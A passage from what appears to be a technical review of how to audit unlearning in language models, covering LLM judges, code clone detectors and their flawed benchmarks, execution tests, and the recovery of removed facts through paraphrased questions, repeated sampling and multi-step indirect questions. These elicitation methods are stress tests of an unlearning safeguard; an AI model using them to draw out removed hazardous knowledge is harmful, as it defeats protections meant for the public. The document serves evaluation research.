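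The results show that a test of wording can miss the copying of a story's events. Without any safeguards, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model copied text almost word for word in 10.5 percent of attempts, and 6.9 percent of its stories had too many matching events. Chen and colleagues then added the filter from Ippolito and colleagues, which stops a model from completing word sequences that are on a stored list. Near-verbatim copying fell to 0.6 percent, but event copying stayed about the same, at 7.2 percent. From OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 Turbo, verbatim copying fell from 2.0 to 0.4 percent, while event copying rose from 1.5 to 3.4 percent.

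The study has no comparison model trained without the novels, so some matching events may come from the opening supplied in the prompt or from plots that many novels share. An unlearning audit could control for this by giving a retain-only model the same openings and counting only the matches beyond the number that model produces.

Later work has used the idea but done little to improve the detector. *ISACL* (2025) reuses the story prompts to study leaks of copyrighted text. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that commercial models often repeat plot elements, themes and character names beyond the passages they copy nearly word for word, but it bases this on reading samples and gives no measured rate. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) studies the copying of style under EU law, in English and Dutch. The models in that study copied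 so much text exactly, around 90 percent of the Dutch forget set, that simple matching would have caught most of it. A current LLM judge would very likely match events better than Flan-T5-XL, but an auditor would still have to measure how much better.

### Why procedures are harder to grade

Hazardous technical knowledge often takes the form of a procedure, which can leak in more ways than a date or a name can. For example, a model asked for a bakery's secret rye bread recipe might list every step without the quantities, or give the whole recipe but let the dough rise for two hours when it needs twelve.

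For a single fact, a reply with the wrong number leaks nothing, as with Answer B. In the recipe, whether a reply with the wrong rising time is a leak depends on who reads it, because the mistake would ruin a beginner's loaf but an experienced baker would notice and correct it. Counting disclosed steps is not enough to decide either, because nine obvious steps may matter less than the one that makes the recipe work. A reply could also reach the same result by a method that is not in the reference, and a judge that only compares the two texts would find no match.

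The knowledge can also be spread over several replies. Suppose a model's replies no longer contain the fact that Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, but one reply gives the liftoff time as 11:38:00 and another gives the breakup time as 11:39:13. A judge that grades each reply separately would pass both, even though anyone could get the 73 seconds by subtracting one time from the other.

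*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) deals with this by collecting related facts that remain in the model, along with the model's confidence in each. A judge then rates from 0 to 5 how surely someone could infer the removed fact from the collection. The judge must use only the collected facts, because prior knowledge of the answer could lead it to overrate how easy the inference is. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) build such cases deliberately in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, a test of whether AI assistants delete stored facts about their users on request. In some cases, the user asks the assistant to forget a conclusion that the user never stated but that follows from two or more things the user did say. An auditor of procedures could do something similar by showing the judge all of a model's replies on one subject together.

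The judge may also lack the expertise to grade the answers. The human checks by Singh, Skow and their colleagues cover answers about historical events and invented authors, which any careful reader can compare with a reference answer. In a technical field, a judge might accept a value that a specialist would recognize as useless.

Partial credit is hard to interpret in these fields. The middle level of the *Leak@k* rubric covers relevant knowledge that does not directly support the correct answer. This knowledge could be a useful fragment of the removed material or ordinary textbook science that the model is supposed to keep. Counting every such reply as a leak would cause many false alarms, but ignoring them all would miss the fragments. Grading a retain-only model's replies with the same rubric would show how often textbook knowledge alone reaches the middle level.

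A judge may also refuse to read the material, because developers train many models to avoid hazardous subjects. Singh and colleagues got no usable verdict from about 1 percent of their calls to the judge on RWKU, where the subjects are harmless, and left those questions out. With hazardous material, refusals would probably be more common for the most detailed replies, so leaving out those replies would remove the worst leaks from the count. An auditor should record these cases as undecided and have a specialist read them. An open-weight judge run on the auditor's own computers keeps the material private, but it may also refuse.

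In a better design, specialists would first list the critical steps and note which ones a knowledgeable reader could not work out alone. The judge would then grade each step against all the replies together, and the specialists would grade a sample of replies without seeing the judge's verdicts. Skow and colleagues found that their judge was weakest on partial disclosures, even for simple biographical facts, so the sample should include many replies that the judge marked harmless.

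## Code clone detectors and their failure rates

Developers sometimes want a model to unlearn program code, such as copyrighted source files or tools for attacking computers. Code is even easier to reword than prose, because most of what makes two programs look different doesn't affect how they run. Software engineers have worked for decades on detecting clones, which are pieces of code where one copies the other or both do the same job. They do this to remove duplicated code, find every copy of a bug or catch plagiarism. An unlearning auditor can use their tools to compare the code a model writes with the code it should have unlearned.

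### Four types of clone

Researchers sort clones into four types. Suppose the reference is this Python function, which adds up the integers from 1 to n:

```
def total(n):
    s = 0
    for i in range(1, n + 1):
        s = s + i
    return s
```

For n = 4 it returns 1 + 2 + 3 + 4, or 10. A Type 1 clone is identical except for comments, blank lines and spacing:

```
def total(n):
    s = 0    # running sum

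    for i in range(1, n + 1):
        s = s + i
    return s
```

A Type 2 clone can also have different names, data types or fixed values:

```
def add_up(limit):
    result = 0
    for k in range(1, limit + 1):
        result = result + k
    return result
```

A Type 3 clone can also have statements added, removed or changed:

```
def add_up(limit):
    if limit < 1:
        return 0
    result = 0
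    for k in range(1, limit + 1):
        result += k
    return result
```

A Type 4 clone does the same job with different code. Here a formula replaces the loop:

```
def add_up(limit):
    return limit * (limit + 1) // 2
```

*Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) applies these clone types to the ways language models reproduce their training code. It treats Type 1 as word-for-word recitation and Type 2 as a model renaming identifiers to fit the user's program.

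A detector also has to reject near misses, like Answer B in the shuttle example. For instance, if `range(1, n + 1)` in the reference is changed to `range(1, n)`, the loop stops one number early and the function returns 6 instead of 10 for n = 4.

### What each kind of detector compares

The simplest detectors compare tokens, which in code are names, numbers, symbols and keywords. *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) names CCFinder and SourcererCC as examples. CCFinder replaces names with placeholders, so a renamed copy looks the same as the original. But token matching has the same weakness as ROUGE-L. The near miss contains 26 of the reference's 28 tokens, while the formula shares little with the reference beyond brackets and a few keywords.

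Other detectors compare syntax trees, which record how the parts of a program are nested. In the reference, the function contains a loop, which contains an addition. DECKARD turns each tree into a list of numbers and looks for similar lists. This approach suits Type 3 clones because an extra statement changes only one branch of the tree. But the formula has no loop, so its tree is very different.

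CCGraph looks for matching program graphs, which link each statement to the statements it depends on. The addition in the reference depends on the starting value of `s` and on the loop that supplies `i`. If a programmer swaps two lines that don't depend on each other, the tree changes but the graph stays the same. The formula also has a different graph, because it calculates the result differently.

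Neural detectors learn from labelled pairs of programs, much as paraphrase classifiers learn from labelled pairs of sentences. ASTNN splits a syntax tree into roughly statement-sized pieces, converts each piece into a vector and combines the vectors. CodeBERT processes code as text and is pretrained on both code and ordinary language. Either could learn to match a loop with a formula that computes the same result if its training data contained enough similar pairs.

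An auditor can also ask a large language model whether two pieces of code "solve identical problems with the same inputs and outputs". *An Empirical Study of LLM-Based Code Clone Detection* (Zhu, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) tested one prompt with this wording, and OpenAI's o3-mini did well with it.

The last approach, and the only one that ignores the programs' text entirely, is to run both programs on the same inputs and compare the outputs. HyClone, a system from Liang, Ying and colleagues (2025), does this after an LLM has assessed the pair. For inputs 4 and 10, the reference and the formula both return 10 and 55, while the near miss returns 6 and 45.

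### A benchmark with wrong labels

Many of the published failure rates come from BigCloneBench, a collection of 8.6 million clone pairs in Java. *Detecting Semantic Clones of Unseen Functionality* (Kitsios, Sovrano and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nine leading neural detectors and found that the developers of all nine had used BigCloneBench.

BigCloneBench contains Java functions that perform 43 common tasks, such as copying a file. A search of a large body of open-source code found functions that might perform each task, and people checked whether each one did. Any two functions that perform the same task count as a clone pair. This is a weakness because people judged single functions, not pairs. One function might copy a file as a small step in installing a program, and another might copy a file while making a backup. BigCloneBench would count them as clones even though they do different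 jobs.

Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul (2022), in *BigCloneBench Considered Harmful for Machine Learning*, examined a sample of the benchmark's least similar code pairs, known as weak Type 3/Type 4. They judged that 86 percent were not clones, and called on researchers to stop training and testing detectors on these labels. Their follow-up, *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection* (2025), put the figure at 93.9 percent, or 84.4 percent on a more cautious count. Nearly the whole benchmark falls in this group. *Recall Before Rerank* (2026), a study of code search, lists about 8.45 million of the 8.61 million pairs as Type 4 and excludes them because the labels are unreliable.

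BigCloneBench also has few non-clones, about 279,000, so a detector that called every pair a clone would have 96.9 percent precision and perfect recall, for an F1 of 98.4 percent. The best F1 in the review by Kitsios and colleagues is 97.8 percent, by the detector CodeGrid. The comparison is a little unfair to CodeGrid because its developers used a subset with equal numbers of clones and non-clones, where calling every pair a clone scores only 66.7 percent. But the subset has the same doubtful labels, and file copying alone accounts for 60 percent of it.

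These faults undermine the high scores for Type 4 detection on BigCloneBench, including 95.0 percent for CodeBERT and 93.8 percent for ASTNN. They also affect recent work such as *A Unified Model for Cross-Domain Clone Detection via Model Merging* (2026), which reports recall between about 0.90 and 0.94 on the weak Type 3/Type 4 pairs. If only 6 in 100 of those pairs are real clones, a detector that flags 90 of them wrongly flags at least 84. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul found in 2025 that such problems affected 139 of the 179 papers they examined, a count they lowered to 128 in a 2026 revision.

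### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by clone type

The wrong labels also affect how to interpret an early test of language models. *Assessing the Code Clone Detection Capability of Large Language Models* (Zhang and Saber, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 300 clone pairs of each type from BigCloneBench, which divides Type 3 by how much of the code is similar. The table shows the share of pairs that each model classified as clones.

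| Clone type | Similarity | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | | 100% | 100% |
| Type 2 | | 56% | 86% |
| Type 3, very strong | 90–100% | 52% | 94% |
| Type 3, strong | 70–90% | 44% | 97% |
| Type 3, moderate | 50–70% | 23% | 87% |
| Weak Type 3 and Type 4 | below 50% | 7% | 23% |

Both models are long out of date, but researchers still cite results like these as evidence that language models cannot detect Type 4 clones. GPT-4 did much better on GPTCloneBench, a set of clones that GPT-3.5 wrote, finding 77 percent of the least similar pairs. Zhang and Saber suggest that GPT models are better at recognising code they generated themselves.

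A simpler explanation is that many of the labels are wrong. If only 6 to 16 percent of the weak pairs in BigCloneBench are real clones, a perfect detector would call only that share clones. GPT-4 called 23 percent of them clones, so it may have accepted too many. The test can't show whether it did, because it included no pairs labelled as non-clones and so gives no false-alarm rate.

### The same models on two datasets

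Zhu and colleagues tested five language models on BigCloneBench and on CodeNet, a collection of solutions to programming competition problems. In CodeNet, two accepted solutions to the same problem count as clones, and solutions to different problems count as non-clones. With its best prompt, o3-mini found 89.1 percent of the CodeNet clones with no false positives, for an F1 of 0.943. Averaged across four prompts, its F1 was 0.52 lower on BigCloneBench than on CodeNet, even though the BigCloneBench pairs were chosen to have the same spread of textual similarity as the CodeNet pairs.

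The gap is widest for the pairs with the least similar code. The table gives each model's best recall on them with any prompt.

| Model | CodeNet | BigCloneBench |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.900 | 0.007 |
| GPT-4o | 0.757 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.671 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.980 | 0.521 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.973 | 0.469 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that high accuracy on competition code does not carry over to open-source software. That may be partly true, but wrong labels in BigCloneBench would produce the same pattern. A careful model would reject most of these pairs, as o3-mini did, and a model that labels pairs as clones too readily would score higher. Llama 3.1 fits this description, because the prompt that gave it the highest recall on CodeNet also lowered its precision to 0.611. An auditor who selected a judge by its BigCloneBench score could choose one of the least reliable models.

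The prompt made a large difference too. GPT-4o-mini had an F1 of 0.832 when asked whether two programs solve the same problem, but at most 0.376 with the other three prompts, which ask about similarity or "clones". Mistral had an F1 of 0.474 with the same-problem prompt and up to 0.934 with the others. Models evidently apply the word "clone" differently, so an auditor's prompt should describe the behaviour to look for.

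Repeating the same question mattered less for most models. In nearly all the five-run tests, the OpenAI models gave the same verdict on over 90 percent of pairs. Llama 3.1 changed at least 20 percent of its verdicts by the second run and at least 40 percent by the fifth. Its F1 still moved by no more than 0.032, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. A stable F1 is therefore of little use to an audit that depends on whether one particular reply leaked.

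### Functions that were not in the training data

A neural detector trained on 43 tasks may have learned those tasks and little about clones in general. To check this, Kitsios and colleagues trained three detectors on some tasks and tested them on others. They also trained on BigCloneBench and tested on code from the programming site Stack Overflow, and vice versa. F1 fell by 31 points on average and by 51 in the worst case.

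When trained on BigCloneBench and tested on Stack Overflow code, CodeBERT, ASTNN and CodeGrid did no better than chance. Half of the test pairs were clones, and the detectors' accuracy was between 48.7 and 51.0 percent. Their F1 scores, between 63.8 and 65.7 percent, are misleadingly high, because calling every pair a clone would have scored 66.7 percent.

The researchers tested language models with example pairs in the prompt, taken either from the same task as the pair being judged or from a different one. Using examples from a different task lowered F1 by only 3 points on average. But the models weren't very good in either case, with F1 between 0.59 and 0.68 for unfamiliar tasks. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul warn that bad labels may account for part of the losses that Kitsios and colleagues report. Bad labels could also be lowering the language models' scores. Even so, the code in a forget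 set is unlikely to resemble any of the 43 tasks, so an auditor has no good reason to trust a detector trained on them.

Rewriting the code can also make detectors fail on familiar tasks. Xu and colleagues collected 51 kinds of small edit that leave a program's behaviour unchanged, such as renaming a variable, and applied them to three datasets. Before the edits, F1 was above 90 percent in 25 combinations of detector and dataset. With all the edits applied together, it fell by at least 10 points in 21 of them. None of the edits replaced one algorithm with another, as the summing formula does.

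In some cases, real clones still scored higher than other pairs after the edits, but all the scores had shifted, so a new cut-off would restore much of the lost accuracy. In others, the scores of clones and non-clones overlapped so much that no cut-off could separate them. Xu and colleagues also found that more editing did not always make detection worse. An auditor should therefore rewrite the reference code in several ways, check that the detector still flags each version, and reset the cut-off if necessary.

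### Near misses and other programming languages

CodeNet's non-clones are easy to reject because they solve different problems. Sun, Uchôa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence*, built a harder test from human-written competition programs in C++, Java and Python. They paired each correct solution with another correct solution to the same problem and with a failed one. The failed solutions were written for the same problem and often look right, so they are a good stand-in for near misses. The ranges cover the three languages, with both programs in each pair written in the same language.

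| Model | Equivalent pairs accepted | Non-equivalent pairs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 80–84% | 83–93% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 59–66% | 91–94% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 50–60% | 65–71% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 2–3% |

The best model tested, o4-mini, missed about one in five equivalent pairs and accepted between 7 and 17 percent of non-equivalent pairs. Mistral accepted almost every pair. A Mistral model of the same size had an F1 of 0.934 in the study by Zhu and colleagues, which shows that testing on easy non-clones can completely hide a detector's false alarms.

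A solution is also labeled as failed if it runs out of time or memory. A program that computes the right results too slowly would still reveal the method, so some of the "wrong" acceptances would be correct in an audit.

Sun and colleagues also tested pairs of programs written in different languages and concluded that current models do not reliably recognise equivalence across languages either. On harder problems, o4-mini was more likely to label programs that behave differently as equivalent. Its verdicts also varied considerably between identical runs, unlike those of o3-mini in the earlier study.

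Smaller models trained to detect clones can miss fewer of them than larger language models do. *Type-IV Code Clone Detection via Layer-Wise Non-Contrastive Representation Learning* (Marchezan, Delcourt and colleagues, 2026) compares three mid-sized language models with the researchers' own embedding model, which they trained on pairs of clones. On Type 4 clones from GPTCloneBench, the language models had precision of at least 0.98 and recall between 0.30 and 0.82. The embedding model had precision between 0.88 and 0.97 and recall between 0.85 and 0.99, but its figures use the best cut-off for each programming language, which an auditor would not know in advance.

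When trained only on Python, the embedding model had a best F1 of 0.925 on pairs of C# programs and a little over 0.7 on pairs of C programs. Both programs in each pair were in the same language, so these scores don't measure how well the model detects translated code. In the rephrased HumanEval test, embeddings missed many Python solutions rewritten in C. By contrast, Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul report that current embedding models score almost perfectly on six other clone datasets, two of them from a study of cross-language clones. Because results vary this much, an auditor has to test the detector on the languages and kind of code being audited.

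Another way to compare programs across languages is to have an LLM describe each one in words, then compare the descriptions. *Identifying and Characterizing Semantic Clones of Solidity Functions* (2026) tried this on functions in Solidity, a language for blockchain programs. GPT-4o wrote the descriptions, three embedding models compared them, and pairs with a similarity above 0.8 counted as clones.

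| Embedding model | Clones flagged | Non-clones passed |
|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 31% | 84% |
| BERT-base | 85% | 28% |
| CodeBERT-base | 93% | 0% |

None of these would be usable in an audit. The fixed cut-off is probably a large part of the reason, since embedding models give different ranges of scores.

### Running both programs

An execution test compares what programs do, so new names, new structure and even a new programming language make no difference to it. HyClone works in four steps:

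1. An LLM decides whether two Python programs are clones.
2. If it says no, it writes a set of test inputs for each program.
3. The system discards inputs that cause errors and runs both programs on the rest.
4. If the outputs match on at least 80 percent of the inputs in each set, the pair counts as a clone after all.

Liang and colleagues tested it on 751 pairs of Python functions, with 16 inputs per program.

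| Model | Clones found by the LLM alone | Clones found with execution | False alarms, LLM alone | False alarms with execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6% | 81% | 1% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 58% | 85% | 10% | 19% |
| Qwen3-235B | 68% | 85% | 13% | 20% |

Running the code found many clones that the models had rejected, and it almost removed the differences between the models. But only about half of the pairs that the full system flagged were clones, which is surprisingly poor for a method that observes behaviour directly.

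Much of this probably comes from HyClone's design. It runs only the pairs the LLM has rejected, so execution can add false alarms but never remove one. The 80 percent rule accepts programs that disagree on a fifth of the inputs. HyClone also compares numerical outputs by cosine similarity, which doesn't depend on magnitude. The lists (1, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 6) have a cosine similarity of 1, and so do any two positive numbers treated as lists of one. If HyClone applies this comparison to single numbers, the near miss that returns 6 instead of 10 would pass as a perfect match.

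Testing on more inputs reduces false alarms but also lowers recall. For GPT-4o-mini, going from one test input to 50 cut false alarms from 190 to 102, while recall fell from 0.90 to 0.74. An auditor can do better because the reference program is known in advance. Someone who understands that program can choose revealing inputs once, require outputs to match exactly apart from rounding, and run every program the model writes, regardless of how an LLM classifies it.

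*EquiBench* (2025), a set of 2,400 program pairs, defines equivalence as identical outputs for all possible inputs. No number of tests can prove this, because, as *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2025) points out, passing a set of tests shows identical behaviour only on those tests. In the summing example, the loop and the formula agree for every n from 1 upwards, but for n = −3 the loop returns 0 and the formula returns 3. They are equivalent only if negative numbers don't count as valid inputs.

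A proof that two programs are equivalent would cover all inputs, but Rice's theorem implies that no procedure can decide equivalence for every pair. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026) asks language models to write proofs for particular pairs in a form that software can check. Models with similar accuracy on yes-or-no questions differed considerably in the proofs they produced. When the models checked individual steps themselves, they accepted 27 of 411 claims that the software had refuted.

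An audit rarely needs a proof, however. If a model's program agrees with the removed one on hundreds of varied inputs, it almost certainly shows how to do the task, even if the two differ in some rare case. A more serious problem is that a program can fail every test and still reveal the method. The loop that stops one number early gives the wrong total for every positive n, but a programmer could fix it in seconds. Models also write fragments, leave out libraries or describe the steps in words, and such output won't run. The auditor could have a programmer or another model make small repairs before testing, but has to limit them, or the helper may supply the missing knowledge.

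Execution tests can also raise false alarms, because almost any model can write a function that adds up integers, whether or not it was trained on the reference. The auditor should run the same tests on code from a retain-only model and give the most weight to functions that the retain-only model cannot write.

The right detector depends on why the developer removed the code. Copyright mostly protects the way a program is written, so an audit for copyrighted code should look for Type 1 to Type 3 clones and can ignore an independently written program that does the same job. An audit for a hazardous tool should also look for Type 4 clones, because a program that behaves the same way is as dangerous as an exact copy.

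### A substitute for prose

Paragraphs can't be run like programs to compare their outputs, but an auditor can test whether a paragraph leaks a removed fact by giving it to a reader who does not know the fact and asking questions about it. If the reader can answer, the paragraph has leaked the fact, whatever words or language it uses. Researchers who evaluate automatic summaries use a similar test, in which a question-answering model answers questions about a document from its summary alone.

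For the shuttle example, the auditor could show the reader one reply at a time and ask how long after launch the shuttle broke apart, with the options 37, 73, 110 and 150 seconds and "cannot tell". With fixed options, the auditor doesn't need to compare the reader's wording with a reference answer. A good reader would choose 73 for the reworded Answer A, the long Answer D and, if they know German, the German Answer C. They would choose 37 for Answer B and "cannot tell" for the vague Answer E. The test also handles hedged replies, which entailment models label neutral. A reader of "Some sources say 73 seconds, but I can't confirm that" would still choose 73.

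The closer together the options are, the more precise a leak has to be to identify the right one. "A little over a minute" is enough to pick 73 from that list, but not from 68, 73, 76 and 79. An auditor can grade partial leaks by starting with options that are far apart and moving them closer together until the reader starts to fail.

The main difficulty is finding a reader who doesn't already know the answer. Any capable language model knows when Challenger broke apart and would choose 73 after reading a blank page. Telling it to use only the text may not be enough. The auditor therefore needs to ask every question twice, with and without the reply, and measure the difference:

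gain = (share of questions answered correctly with the reply) − (share answered correctly without it)

If a reader gets 95 percent right without the reply, the reply can add at most 5 percentage points, and the test is almost useless. Invented facts avoid this problem because no reader has seen them. For real facts, the auditor can use a smaller model as the reader, one that fails the questions without help, or replace identifying names so that the reader cannot tell which event the text describes. The auditor can also repeat the test with replies from a retain-only model to check whether plausible guesses are enough to lead the reader to the right option.

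For a procedure such as the bread recipe, a weak reader misses leaks that an expert could use, and a strong reader may fill the gaps from general knowledge. Testing with both would show who could benefit from a reply.

Two methods already used on unlearned models resemble this test. Rezaei and colleagues had GPT-4o match each reply to the nearest of several candidate answers, and adding a "cannot tell" option would separate out the poor matches. The judge in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* predicts whether someone could infer a removed fact, and giving the text to an actual reader would check that prediction. If that reader is a model, an auditor would still need to measure its error rate by having people answer the same questions from the same replies.

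## Asking for the removed knowledge in other words

A detector can check only the answers a model gives to the auditor's questions, so the auditor also has to vary the questions and then decide what it proves if one answer out of many is correct.

Unlearning usually works on fixed examples. For each question in the forget set, the developer adjusts the model's weights to make the reference answer less likely to follow that question. The same weights also process other wordings of the question, so the effect spreads to some of them, but the training does not measure how far.

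### Counting a fact as forgotten only if every answer fails

Singh and colleagues measure this with a worst-case score:

worst-case score = (facts that at least one answer gives away) ÷ (all facts tested)

Their test set, LPF (Less Prominent Facts), has 100 questions whose answers the model should forget, covering five historical subjects, including the Challenger disaster. Three small language models each wrote five paraphrases of every question. The researchers gave the unlearned model each paraphrase twice, once alone and once after three questions with answers about facts it should keep, to encourage it to answer. An LLM judge compares each of the 30 resulting answers per fact with the reference answer. The fact counts as forgotten only if none of the 30 matches.

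A 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 76 percent on this measure before any unlearning, 31 points more than when the researchers asked each question once in its original wording. After unlearning, the worst-case score was up to 43 points higher than the original-wording score. The gap was largest for RMU, which scrambles the model's internal representation of the forget set. On RWKU, the test set about famous people, the researchers used nine paraphrases per question. The gap was 17 points for the original model and 6 to 28 points for the unlearned ones.

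The model with the 31-point gap had not been unlearned, so its gap shows only that a small model answers inconsistently and does better with more attempts. Some of the gap in the unlearned models must have the same cause. An auditor should therefore compare an unlearned model's worst-case score with the original model's worst-case score, not with its own score on single questions.

The 43-point gap also comes from a short training run, with five passes through the forget set and one wording per question. Singh and colleagues also trained models for much longer, either on several paraphrases of each question or on the original wording alone, with about the same number of training steps. Training on paraphrases had mixed results. It lowered RMU's worst-case score from 19 percent to 12, but made the score slightly worse for two other methods, raising it from 3 percent to 6 for NPO and from 29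 to 32 for SimNPO.

The researchers also tried rewriting each question as a fill-in-the-blank sentence and, separately, giving the first few letters of the answer as a hint. Neither raised any method's worst-case score by more than a point. The 30 answers had apparently already revealed almost everything that short English questions of this kind could, though the researchers did not test conversations with several turns.

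Yüce and colleagues reuse the protocol and make the fairer comparison. They measure forget quality, the percentage by which unlearning lowers the original model's worst-case score. One of their results shows how much a test with fixed wording can miss. They compared two methods on a small Llama model that had learned about the TOFU authors, using extraction strength, which measures how readily a model completes the exact reference answer. A method that concentrates unlearning on nouns cut extraction strength from 0.706 to 0.047, and their own method cut it to 0.035. The two look almost equally good by that measure, but the noun method lowered the worst-case score by only 41 percent, compared with 84 percent for theirs.

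### Which rewordings left the most access

Some types of paraphrase get around unlearning better than others. Skow and colleagues rewrote questions using 25 types of paraphrase from a linguistic catalogue, then measured how probable the reference answer remained after each. Changes involving modal verbs, such as "can" and "could", left the answer most accessible in all three model families they tested. Moving part of the question into a subordinate clause and changing the kind of sentence, for instance from a question to a command, also ranked high, though their order varied between models.

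The question "Could you say how long after launch the shuttle broke apart?" contains a modal verb and a subordinate clause. Many people would ask a chatbot the question this way, so an auditor can't dismiss such rewordings as tricks.

In one example from the study, a question began "What is the full name" and gave an author's date and place of birth. After unlearning, the model still assigned the reference answer a probability of 0.621. When the question began "Tell me the full name" instead, the probability was 0.827. Skow and colleagues observe that the more effective rewordings often change how the speaker asks for the information. These are probabilities of one fixed answer, so they don't show what the model would write on its own, but even 0.621 is high enough to suggest that the model had retained the fact.

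For the worst-case protocol, Singh and colleagues told the paraphrasing models to return questions, which rules out commands such as "Tell me". An auditor who uses the protocol should also ask the models for commands and polite requests.

### Guessing right by chance

More attempts also give a model more chances to guess. If each guess is right with probability g, and the guesses are independent, the probability that at least one of n guesses is right is

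1 − (1 − g)ⁿ

For a yes/no question, the probability g of guessing correctly is 0.5, so at least one of three independent guesses is correct with probability 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 percent. If one correct answer counts as remembering a fact, a model that knows none of the facts would appear to remember most of them.

| Chance of one guess being right | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 30 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
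| 1 in 2 (yes or no) | 50% | 87.5% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 4 (four options) | 25% | 57.8% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 3.0% | 26.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 3.0% |

In practice, a model's guesses are not independent. A model that wrongly answers "no" to one wording will tend to answer "no" to the next, which usually makes the true figures lower than these. But a model that tends to answer "yes" does well if "yes" is usually right. Singh and colleagues list several yes/no questions from TOFU, such as whether an author has received international recognition, and the correct answer to all of them is "yes".

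LPF avoids most of this problem by asking for names, dates and places, but such answers can be easier to guess than they look. In an example from *Leak@k*, the question is which number will replace bus route 666 to Hel, in Poland, and the answer is 669. A model trained without the news article produced gibberish when it always chose the most likely next token. When the researchers sampled 64 answers, one gave 669, presumably because a new route number is likely to be close to the old one.

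The formula also applies to the detector's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless answers and its errors are independent, then with 30 harmless answers per fact, it will raise at least one false alarm for 26 percent of the facts. A specificity that is adequate for single answers can therefore be too low for worst-case scoring.

The remedy for both problems is to test a retain-only model with the same questions, paraphrases and judge. Its worst-case score shows how much lucky guesses and false alarms contribute. LPF has no such baseline, because its facts are real and the model learned them in its original training. The missing baseline matters little for a method that scores near zero, but a score of 12 percent could include some guesses.

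### Sampling the same question many times

A model can give different answers even when the wording of the question stays the same. Most unlearning benchmarks use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, so the same question always gets the same answer. Chatbots usually sample instead, choosing among the likely tokens at random. A fact that never appears under greedy decoding may appear in one of every hundred sampled answers.

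*Leak@k* measures this with a score of the same name:

leak@k = the expected highest score among k sampled answers

The method works with any detector that scores answers from 0 to 1. To reduce noise, the researchers sample 200 answers to each question, take the highest score in every possible group of k answers, and average those scores. If each answer has a 1 percent chance of leaking a fact, there is a 72 percent chance that at least one of 128 answers leaks it.

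The study suggests why rare leaks can be so complete. Greedy decoding may never select the first token of the removed answer because another token is slightly more likely. Once sampling selects that first token, the model assigns much higher probability to the tokens that follow and produces the rest of the answer.

The table shows results for a small Llama model on TOFU, scored by an entailment model, with the most random sampling the researchers tried.

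| Model | 1 answer | 16 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.723 | 0.886 |
| Retain-only | 0.169 | 0.447 | 0.622 |
| GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.653 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.558 | 0.745 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.288 | 0.602 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.041 |

Because models' scores rise steeply with more answers, *Leak@k* concludes that almost all existing methods fail to make them forget. But the retain-only model's score also rises, from 0.169 to 0.622, even though that model was never trained on the authors in question. Most of the increase for NPO therefore can't be evidence of surviving knowledge.

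Skow and colleagues use a formula that corrects for this kind of baseline:

residual access = (unlearned − retain-only) ÷ (original − retain-only)

A residual access of 0 means the unlearned model matches the retain-only model, and 1 means it matches the model before unlearning. The measure was applied to answer probabilities, but it also works for these scores. NPO's residual access rises from 0.31 with one sampled answer per question to 0.47 with 128, a much smaller change than the raw scores suggest. GradDiff's rises from 0.77 to 0.81, so GradDiff left most of the knowledge in place, and one sampled answer per question was enough to show this.

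Sampling more answers makes the test more sensitive up to a point. The gap between the original and retain-only models grows from 0.12 with one answer to 0.28 with 16, but it is 0.26 with 128. On this test, sampling more than 16 answers made it no easier to distinguish a model trained on the facts from one that wasn't.

LoUK's results show why one sampled answer can still mislead. Its score for a single answer is far below the retain-only model's, but with 128 answers the two scores are nearly equal. The researchers' own method, RULE, repeatedly samples the model's answers during training and adds any leaking answers to the forget set, so the model also unlearns its own rewordings. Its scores are very low, far below the retain-only model's. That may suit a developer who wants to block hazardous material, but a model that had never learned the facts would not behave this way.

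Measured leakage also depends on the sampling settings. Top-p limits the model to the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p. On TOFU, leakage hardly rose with the number of answers when p was 0.2, even when the other main setting, temperature, was high, but it climbed when p was 1. An auditor should use the most permissive settings available to the model's users and apply the same settings to the retain-only model.

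### Approaching the fact indirectly

A question can also ask for a fact indirectly, through other facts. Shah, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unlearning Mirage*, generate such questions automatically. Before the model undergoes unlearning, they ask it about a person, such as Stephen King, and break its reply into simple statements, like "King wrote *The Shining*." They then ask about each new item and build a network of linked facts. "Name the author of the book *The Shining*" takes one step through this network. "Name the author of the book whose protagonist was named Jack Torrance" takes two, because the model has to identify the book first.

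Twelve unlearning methods were applied to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with people from RWKU as the targets. The table shows the percentage of questions the model answered correctly.

| | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 98.6 | 97.2 | 84.1 |
| Average after unlearning | 20.1 | 27.0 | 33.9 |
| Most thorough method (ULD) | 11.2 | 18.7 | 28.1 |
| Least thorough method (task vectors) | 28.3 | 44.5 | 54.1 |

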